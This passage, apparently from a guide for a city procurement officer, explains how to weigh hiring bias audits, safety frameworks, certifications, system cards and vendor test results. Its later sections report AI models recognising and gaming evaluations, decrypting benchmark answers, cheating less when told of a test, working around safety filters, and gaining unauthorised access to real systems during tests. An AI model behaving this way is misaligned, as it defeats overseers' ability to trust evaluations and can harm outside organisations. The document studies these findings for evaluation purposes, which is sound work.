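Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That is compatible with the Cornell result, since a single report can contain dozens of ratios. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

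Publication reveals some unfavourable numbers, which is a point in the law's favour. But many of the numbers were weakly connected to the employer that posted them.

About 16% of the reports used test data, meaning anything other than records from real use of the software. The law allows this when there are too few real records for a statistically meaningful audit. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random number function to generate the applicants' scores. Random scores favour no group, so with enough of them the impact ratio ends up near 1 whether or not the real software is biased. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

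Three quarters of the reports used real records, but auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same software. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some results. Pooling is legal and gives the auditor more data, but an applicant to one of these companies may be reading mostly about other companies' applicants, and usually can't tell how much of the data came from the company they applied to.

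Using the median to audit scoring software can also hide a disparity at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median. The audit correctly reports an impact ratio of 1. If the employer then interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and these are 130 men and 70 women, the interview rates are 13% and 7% and the ratio is 0.54.

The law has no pass mark, but some auditors and vendors added their own verdicts. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even where race or sex was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A reader who sees "passed" in such a report should ask which standard the auditor applied and who set it.

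### Two hundred applicants of unrecorded sex

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half of them.

If the software that selected 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women also rejected 200 people whose sex nobody recorded, the published ratio would still be 0.84. The ratio with complete records would depend on the sex of those 200 people.

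| The 200 rejected applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 0.84 for women |
| All women | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 420 of 1,200 (35%) | 0.70 for women |
| Half women, half men | 500 of 1,100 (45.5%) | 420 of 1,100 (38.2%) | 0.84 for women |
| All men | 500 of 1,200 (41.7%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 0.99 for men |

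If all 200 were women, the ratio would fall to 0.70, below the usual guideline of 0.8. Even 127 women among the 200 would be enough to bring it below 0.8. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.84 in good faith when the true one is below 0.8.

The law requires the summary to state how many people the auditor left out, but not how many of them the software selected. A reader then has to allow for both possibilities. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown sex, the group's true selection rate lies between

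*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

For the women in the example, that is between 35% and about 52%. Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.70 and 1.03.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants. For 70% of the impact ratios, the lower bound was below 0.8. They acknowledged that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share fell to 28%. The 28% figure seems the better estimate, though people who decline to state their race or sex may well differ from those who do. Either way, when many applicants are missing, the officer should read a ratio just above 0.8 as the middle of a range.

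### How well the city checked

DCWP looked at 32 companies that had published audits and identified one problem. Auditors for the New York State Comptroller, who examines the work of public bodies, found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

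The 17 are potential violations, not companies, so they do not show what share of the 32 companies broke the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. (Both write for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits under the law.) If all 17 were real, the city had caught at most about 6% of the problems, even though it had these companies' audits to review. The group did not include companies that had published nothing.

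Complaints were unlikely to reveal any violations that DCWP missed. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's information line with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had listed.

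Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. But for the period the Comptroller examined, an employer's clean record with the city was very weak evidence that its audit met even the law's modest requirements.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

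A city law is at least written by someone other than the companies that must obey it, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much twelve companies had promised. The SaferAI researchers drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They divided the criteria into four equally weighted groups: how the company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable, what safeguards it applies, and who in the company makes and checks the decisions. A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 50% if the framework covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "we will"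 scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure written commitments, not how safe a company's models are or how much of the necessary work it does.

The details are more useful than the totals because they show how rarely the frameworks define what counts as passing. No company scored above 10% for stating a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Many thresholds for dangerous capabilities use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining how much help to an attacker is meaningful. An exception is one of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework for AI that improves itself, which is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained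 for several months. An outsider with the right data could check whether a model had crossed it.

Some of the standards that companies must meet can also change. The version of Anthropic's framework in the study allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. The clause is understandable, because a company that holds back alone may fall behind a less careful one. But it means Anthropic could comply with its framework while offering less protection than a reader of the main text would expect.

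A company can also rewrite the whole document. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In February 2026, after the scoring, Anthropic published a new version that removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, and explained its reasons at length. A statement that a model "complies with our safety framework" therefore means little until the officer knows which version was in force at launch.

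Critics could object that the benchmark is unfair, because aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and nobody yet knows how to calculate an acceptable level of risk for an AI model. Firm promises made too early could also commit companies to the wrong tests. Stelling and colleagues accept much of this and describe their criteria as aspirational, but they reply that a company that adopted its peers' best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

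That reply works better for some criteria than for others. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices reach only 39%, which suggests that the methods are missing. In governance they reach 75%, while the median is 20%. A company doesn't need new science to appoint a risk officer or set up a risk committee, as banks have long done, so being young is a poor excuse for not doing so. Fairness matters less to the officer assessing the claim than to the companies. A vague promise may be reasonable for a young industry, but a claim to have kept it still carries little information.

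The scores have limits. A company that sets a clear threshold far too high can score as well as one that sets it sensibly, and the researchers did not check whether companies kept their promises (critics have disputed whether OpenAI did). Small differences in rank mean little. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which also assesses conduct outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

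The officer can check any promise in a framework by trying to describe an event that would break it. Hardly any event would break a promise merely to consider outside testing.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An outside standards committee wrote the rule behind the certificate in the city's file, and an outside certification body checked compliance with it. Both the rule and the check cover a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs its AI work.

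To get the certificate, the vendor first decides which parts of its business the system will cover. It sets a policy and objectives, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, and chooses measures to deal with them. An annex to the standard lists 38 possible measures, called controls, on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and information for users. The vendor may omit a control if it justifies the omission in a document called the statement of applicability. It must then run internal audits, have its managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. The certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and inspects a sample of records to see whether the vendor does what it has written down. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

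None of this requires the certification body to ask the assistant any questions about housing support. One of the controls covers testing, but the vendor defines its own tests and the criteria for using them. Suppose the vendor decides that 85% correct answers are enough, measures 87% and files the report. An auditor can confirm that the vendor had a criterion, applied it and kept the record. A competitor that sets its threshold at 98% and meets it gets the same certificate.

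There is still a good argument for caring about management systems, because the vendor changes its assistant every few weeks. A test result from spring is weak evidence about the version residents use in autumn, but a routine for checking each update applies to every later version. A vendor that reviews its incidents properly is also more likely to notice that the assistant is quoting last year's income limits. The certificate is therefore some evidence that such errors will get fixed, though it shows very little about how many there are now.

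The officer can learn more from the certificate by asking for three documents behind it. The scope statement shows whether the certificate covers the team that builds the benefits assistant or only, for example, the vendor's data centre. The statement of applicability shows which controls the vendor left out and why. The third document is the vendor's acceptance criteria for the assistant, with the latest results. If the criterion is 85% correct answers, the vendor can follow its procedures and still ship an assistant that gets about one question in seven wrong.

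## Check whether the reported tests cover the product and support the claim

A test result, such as 87% correct answers, is the first item in the city's file that describes how the assistant behaves. It helps the officer only if the vendor tested the assistant residents will use, or something close to it, and a bad assistant would have scored worse.

### The tested system and the one on sale

Suppose the vendor built its assistant on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and attaches Anthropic's system card as evidence of safety. Anthropic tested its own model but not the vendor's additions, so a resident can still lose her housing support because the vendor added an outdated rule.

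Settings can affect test results even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted customers. Anthropic ran some tests on Fable and others on Mythos, and it notes which. It also found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of its website, claude.ai. A system prompt is the standing text that a product puts before the user's message. The vendor's assistant has a different one, so the claude.ai results may not carry over.

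The tested version can also have fewer safeguards than the one on sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards the company applies in production. In that test, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared. Customers who get those safeguards are presumably better protected than this result suggests, but the officer should ask whether the vendor's assistant has them.

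Developers sometimes test one configuration and infer the results for another. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, for Mythos 5, and said Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model is the same. The inference is sensible, but readers should treat the two claims as evidence from a single test.

The tests also need to match the product's languages and intended use. Anthropic states that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, so an error rate measured in English probably understates the rate for residents who write in Somali. If a vendor tested its assistant only on finding the right form, the results don't show how accurately it decides who qualifies.

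The date of a document also matters. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and revised it two days later. The first version described the initial form of the safeguards concerning frontier language model development, which Anthropic had since changed. Anthropic also corrected figures in three sections that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". An officer who saved the card on the day of release would have missed both revisions. Anthropic deserves some credit for the changelog, because readers have no way to notice changes when a developer silently replaces the file.

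The officer can ask the vendor for a one-page list of the model and its version, the date of the system prompt, the active safeguards, the languages tested and the dates of the tests. The officer can also ask which changes make the vendor test again.

### Agents without safety documents of their own

Many vendors would struggle to fill in that page from published material. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools and limited supervision. It recorded 45 items of public information on each, up to the end of 2025. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies puts the number at two.) The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and they could document outside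 testing for only three.

A card for the underlying model omits much of what matters here, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory and the rules around it. Thirteen of the 30 were enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build agents for their own work, and these are the most similar to the city's assistant. Public information was missing for 66% of the platforms' safety items, compared with 44% for chat products.

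HubSpot's Breeze, for example, runs on OpenAI's models, and customers build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot lists compliance certifications and mentions a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, but Staufer and colleagues couldn't find the test's method or results. Customers help design the agent but can't inspect the model's workings, and HubSpot can't foresee every use, so a test by either one alone would miss part of the product.

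The researchers tested nothing themselves, so a blank means only that they found no public information. The company may well have run tests. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. The data are also a year old. A vendor may therefore have good results that it will show a serious buyer in confidence, so the officer may as well ask for them.

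### Reading one result from start to finish

Once the document matches the product, the officer can turn to the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), provides a useful checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Most of the questions apply to any test, including a test on housing support. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can still meet the standard.

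The officer should first find out what the vendor measured. Under STREAM, a report should give the number and type of questions, the scoring method, and a sample question with a response. The sample is often the most revealing part. If the question is "What is housing support?", a score of 97% isn't impressive. A familiar test name can also be misleading, because the developer may have changed the test. McCaslin and colleagues point out that when OpenAI tested its o3 model, it changed ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test, to require open-ended answers. That made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader can't compare the score directly with published scores on the original.

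Readers also need to know what result would have crossed the developer's risk threshold. In autumn 2026, Anthropic had expert teams use Claude Mythos 5.2 in a biology exercise. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked what higher score would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, readers can't tell whether the model passed comfortably or narrowly, or rule out that Anthropic would have raised the threshold if the score had been higher.

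A test can miss a dangerous ability if the testers don't try hard to bring it out. STREAM asks which model version the developer tested, which safeguards were active, and how the testers prompted the model. If the safeguards were on, a low score may only mean that the model refused, and someone who gets around them may get much better results. The city, by contrast, needs results for the assistant exactly as residents will use it, including residents who leave out much of their situation or keep repeating a question.

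Readers also need a baseline to interpret a score. An assistant that gets 5% of eligibility questions wrong is better than the city's phone staff if they get 8% wrong, and worse if they get 2% wrong. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, and most participants said they could not have done it in the 16 hours available. Both are opinions, and measuring a second group that worked without the model would give stronger evidence.

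Finally, the developer usually decides what the test results mean. STREAM asks developers to report how long staff had to interpret the results before launch, whether anyone disagreed, and what evidence would have proved the conclusion wrong. McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers will withhold details that could help an attacker. They recommend showing those details to an independent body and including that body's statement in the report.

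These questions can be tried on a single sentence from Anthropic's summary of its tests of Mythos 5.1. It concerns an influence campaign, in which an AI agent tries to manipulate opinion covertly. A "helpful-only" variant of the model scored within the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets in place of people. (A test is saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer separates them.)

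| Question | What the sentence contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What did Anthropic measure? | Performance in an influence campaign against simulated targets | Pass |
| What was the threshold? | A named threshold with an associated range, but no score that would settle the matter | Partial pass |
| How hard did it try? | It used a variant without safeguards | Pass |
| What was the baseline? | None | Fail |
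| Who drew the conclusion? | Anthropic, which gives two reasons | Pass for the reasons, but no outside opinion |

A summary has to be short, so readers should look for the score and comparisons in the card's separate section on this test. Choosing the helpful-only variant was right because the question was what the model can do without restrictions. The admission is also easy to believe because it is unflattering.

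Anthropic's two reasons for setting the result aside are fair, but they would apply equally to a dangerous model, so the inference is weak. The sentence should barely change a reader's belief, and the officer should treat manipulation as a risk that this test did not settle. Three weeks later, Anthropic did supply a comparison in the card for Opus 5.5. A similar variant of Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 on Anthropic's influence campaign test and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. If the test is saturated, though, small differences near the top may mean little.

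### No failures in 300 trials

Vendors like to report that nothing went wrong. Suppose this one ran 300 test conversations and the assistant never gave seriously harmful advice. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of a clean record in *n* conversations is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

An assistant that fails in 1% of conversations has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of completing 300 test conversations without a failure. By the usual 95% convention, the vendor's result is therefore compatible with any failure rate up to about 1%. If residents hold a million conversations with the assistant, that could mean up to about 10,000 failures.

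A shortcut gives the same answer. Setting the formula equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the highest compatible rate is roughly

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the vendor would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, according to what statisticians call the rule of three.

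| True failure rate | Failures in a million conversations | Chance of none in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 97% |

The value of a clean record depends on which assistants the officer is trying to tell apart. A good assistant that fails in 0.01% of conversations has a 0.97 chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, while a bad one that fails in 1% has a 0.049 chance. The likelihood ratio is about 20, so a clean record is strong evidence for the good assistant. If the bad one fails in only 0.1% of conversations, its chance of a clean record is 0.74 and the ratio drops to about 1.3. A few hundred trials can therefore distinguish a good assistant from one that fails a hundred times as often, but can barely distinguish it from one that fails ten times as often.

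The calculation shows only which rates the 300 trials can rule out by themselves. The true rate may be far below 1%, and the officer may have other grounds for thinking so.

The 1% limit also rests on assumptions that favor the vendor. If the 300 conversations are 30 rewordings each of 10 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 10 independent trials, and 10 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. If the person or program grading the answers notices only half of the failures, the limit for 300 trials doubles to about 2%. And if the vendor wrote all the questions in tidy English, the result may not apply to a tired resident typing on a phone.

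The number of trials can matter more than whether the record is perfect. One failure in 3,000 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.16%, so it is better evidence than no failures in 300. Large samples can also reveal rare behaviour that small tests would probably miss. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launching helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. A 300-trial test would miss behaviour that rare at least 97% of the time.

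### Safety scores that follow general ability

A vendor can run enough trials to get a precise measurement, but it may still be measuring the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score for general capability, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it. They found that results on many of the benchmarks followed it closely. A newer model tends to score higher on these benchmarks simply because it is more capable, and its developer can present the gain as progress on safety.

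A test score that reflects a model's general capability is still partly useful to the city, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes about income limits, so fewer residents wrongly give up on a benefit. But the score is poor evidence if the vendor uses it to support a different claim, such as that the assistant admits when it doesn't know, because a very capable model might still guess, and do so more persuasively.

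Some of the 2026 results don't rise with capability, which makes them more informative. Mythos 5.1 outperformed its predecessors on most of Anthropic's capability tests, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations but had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests to agents. A vendor can help the officer by showing results from the same safety test for two or three models of different ability. If the most capable model always scores best, the test probably adds little to a general ranking.

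### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The effect on the overall score seems to have been small. When an improved check flagged three more answers that a single agent had reached by unintended routes, Anthropic lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Still, Anthropic had not intended the model to look up the answers, and readers of the original score had no reason to suspect that it had.

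The worry with safety tests is that a model behaves well because it knows someone is watching. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* how Anthropic has tried to measure how often this happens. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated behaviour audit, using tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

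The 43% is not a rate of deception, because the model may have made a different choice in those transcripts and still have behaved acceptably. According to cheema, the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of test recognition's effect on the model's behaviour, which readers would need to correct the other results.

Correcting for differences between tests and real use can make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar decisions during real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what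 the test was about.

They then varied what they told the models. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming a purpose shifted the results substantially. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted them in opposite directions.

A smaller experiment by another LessWrong contributor, peralice (2026), fits this pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* put models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line may have had such a large effect on Fable 5.2 because it reveals the test's purpose as well as its existence. The findings come from a few days' work in a single environment, and peralice calls them tentative. But if the drop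 is typical, a developer could make a model appear to cheat several times less often by adding one sentence to the prompt, perhaps without meaning to.

So it makes more sense for the officer to prefer test results that resemble real use than to mark every safety score down by a fixed amount. For the city's assistant, that means tests using questions residents have actually sent, with their spelling mistakes and missing details, entered through the same web page residents use.

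### Simulations connected to the internet

A developer can also be mistaken about its own test. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported on a review of 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations. Most such evaluations take place without an internet connection, and the testers tell the model so. But in three incidents, involving six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

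Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The same outside partner had built the evaluations involved in all four incidents. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released models have.

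Anyone who read a report on these tests before July would have been told that the models were working in isolation, which the developer also mistakenly believed. Anthropic's first search missed some of the transcripts with internet access, and so missed the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

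A small sample can easily miss incidents this rare. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 300 randomly chosen runs in full would have had only about a 1.3% chance of finding any of the six.

It is harder to say what the incidents imply about the models, because a model that breaks into a system it believes is simulated is doing what the test asked. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The fault in the test setup also weakened a safety statement about a later model. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited greater uncertainty after these disclosures and raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

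If the city's vendor tests an assistant that can open or change residents' files, the officer should ask whether the test used real records or a copy, and who checked.

### What clearance has meant for medical AI

Medical AI is one of the few kinds of AI product that have been through official market clearance for long enough to show what clearance implies. Researchers have compared what manufacturers published with what happened afterwards.

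van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, listed 100 AI products for reading medical images. All had a CE mark as medical devices. The researchers searched the scientific literature for each product and found no peer-reviewed evidence that it worked for 64 of them.

Van Leeuwen and others repeated the survey with products listed in March 2023 and reported the results in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025). Of 173 products from 90 vendors, 66% now had at least one peer-reviewed paper. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share rose from 39% to 81%, so some products that lacked papers in the first survey gained them later. A hospital that bought one of these products in 2020 may have had to decide without that evidence.

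Most of the papers measured technical performance or diagnostic accuracy, for instance how often the software finds a tumour in stored images. Only 31% of the products had a study of the software's later effects, such as whether it improved radiologists' decisions, helped patients or saved money. Of the newer papers, 45% were independent of the vendor. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, a later survey of 16 CE-marked products, found no peer-reviewed evidence for six of them, and none of the 60 studies it covered measured patient outcomes.

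These surveys cover only the part of the evidence that a buyer can check. European law requires clinical evidence before a medical device gets its CE mark, but the file isn't public, so a product without a published paper may still have a good study in that file. The vendor's technical documentation may likewise contain good tests that the officer can't see.

In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but need not prove in a new trial that it helps patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had reported clinical studies for about half of the authorised devices and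 stated that there had been none for a quarter.

Recalls offer a rough way to see whether the missing studies matter. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. After adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

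Untested products may be recalled more because they fail more often, but there are other possible explanations. Products made by publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, an even stronger association. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. Large companies also sell more units, so more users can discover a fault, and the companies may be more willing to announce it. A recall happens only when someone finds a problem and acts on it, so a bad device that nobody examines closely may never be recalled.

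A second study found a weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. But the rate was also 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% for software alone, so the kind of device may explain some of the difference. After the researchers adjusted for this and other features, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped almost completely.

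The raw counts still give a rough likelihood ratio if we exclude the 180 devices for which it was unclear whether a study existed and treat "never recalled" as a crude stand-in for "acceptable". Of the 693 devices without a recall, 492 (71%) had a clinical study, compared with 13 of the 30 recalled devices (43%). The ratio is 0.71 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.6, though the adjusted figures suggest that the real one is smaller. The 1.6 estimate is higher than the 1.01 for finding a model card on Hugging Face, and it comes from products that regulators had already cleared.

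## Look for what was left out, with findings from greenwashing research

Suppose the vendor's table of error rates covers English and Spanish, but one in ten residents who claim benefits speaks Somali. Even if every figure in the table is correct, the officer has to decide what to infer from the missing error rate for Somali, and economists have an argument for assuming the worst.

### Why silence should be bad news

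Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Five hypothetical vendors sell assistants that answer 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of eligibility questions correctly. Each vendor knows its own figure, can prove it at no cost, and wants buyers to rate its assistant as highly as possible.

If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average, 80%, from every vendor. The vendors at 90% and 100% publish because their figures are higher. Buyers then know that a silent vendor is one of the other three, which average 70%, so the vendor at 80% publishes. The last two average 65%, so the vendor at 70% publishes too. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the vendor at 60% with nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can work out its figure from its silence.

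The argument needs conditions that often fail, such as publishing costing nothing. If it costs a vendor the equivalent of 11 points, perhaps because testing in Somali means hiring translators, the vendor at 80% keeps quiet, because publishing would lift it only 10 points above the silent group's average of 70%.

Buyers also have to know that the vendor has a figure to publish. Suppose there are ten vendors, two at each level, and one of each pair has never run the test. The five untested vendors have no result to publish, and buyers can't tell them apart from the tested vendors at 60% and 70% that stay silent. These seven average about 76%, so silence is now only a mildly bad sign. Null compliance, the difficulty with New York's missing hiring audits, is a legal version of the same problem. An untested assistant is still a risk for the city, but the remedy is to test it, whereas a vendor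 that tested its assistant and hid the result needs to explain why.

Finally, buyers have to be able to check the figure, and they have to notice when it is missing and draw the right conclusion.

### Readers are too kind

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the last of these conditions in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and a receiver had to act on what the sender showed. Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, revealing favourable information and withholding unfavourable information. But many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld.

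The senders also expected this. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they thought receivers would do, and on average they were right.

In the example of the five vendors, if buyers assume that a silent vendor's assistant gets 75% of questions right, the vendors at 60% and 70% both do better by staying silent. Their true average is 65%, so buyers overrate them by 10 points on average. A higher assumed score gives more vendors a reason to stay silent.

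Receivers in the laboratory game were too trusting when they got no repeated feedback, and most procurement officers are in a similar position. A city buys a benefits assistant once every few years and may never learn what the vendors left out. An officer spending public money may be warier than a player in the game, but a missing column in a long document is also easier to overlook than a gap in a simple game.

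An article on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". The officer can do something similar without their help by listing the figures the city needs before opening the vendor's file, so that a missing Somali result leaves a visible blank on the list.

### Selective disclosure and how to measure it

Companies can disclose information and still make themselves look better than they are. Greenwashing means presenting a company or product as better for the environment than it is, and a company can do much of this with carefully chosen true statements.

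Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, found a way to measure this. They studied 4,750 listed companies with headquarters in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007, using data from Trucost, a firm that estimates environmental damage. For each company they took the share of relevant environmental indicators, such as pollutants, for which it published a worldwide figure. They then subtracted the share of its total damage that those indicators accounted for:

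selective disclosure = share of indicators published − share of damage they cover

In their example, a railway company has 27 relevant pollutants. It looks very open because it publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%, but those 22 cause only 51% of its damage, so its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that publishes only its worst pollutant gets a negative score, because it has hidden a lot but not what matters most.

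The officer can do the same calculation for the assistant. Suppose it covers ten benefits and the vendor publishes error rates for eight. If the two missing ones, housing support and disability allowance, make up 60% of the money residents claim, the published rates cover only the other 40%. The score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is worse than the railway's. The city is better placed than the vendor to do this because it has the caseload figures.

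A company that publishes nothing scores zero on this measure, the same as one that publishes everything. Marquis and Toffel repeated their analysis without the companies that had published nothing and got nearly the same results.

### Scrutiny can help or backfire

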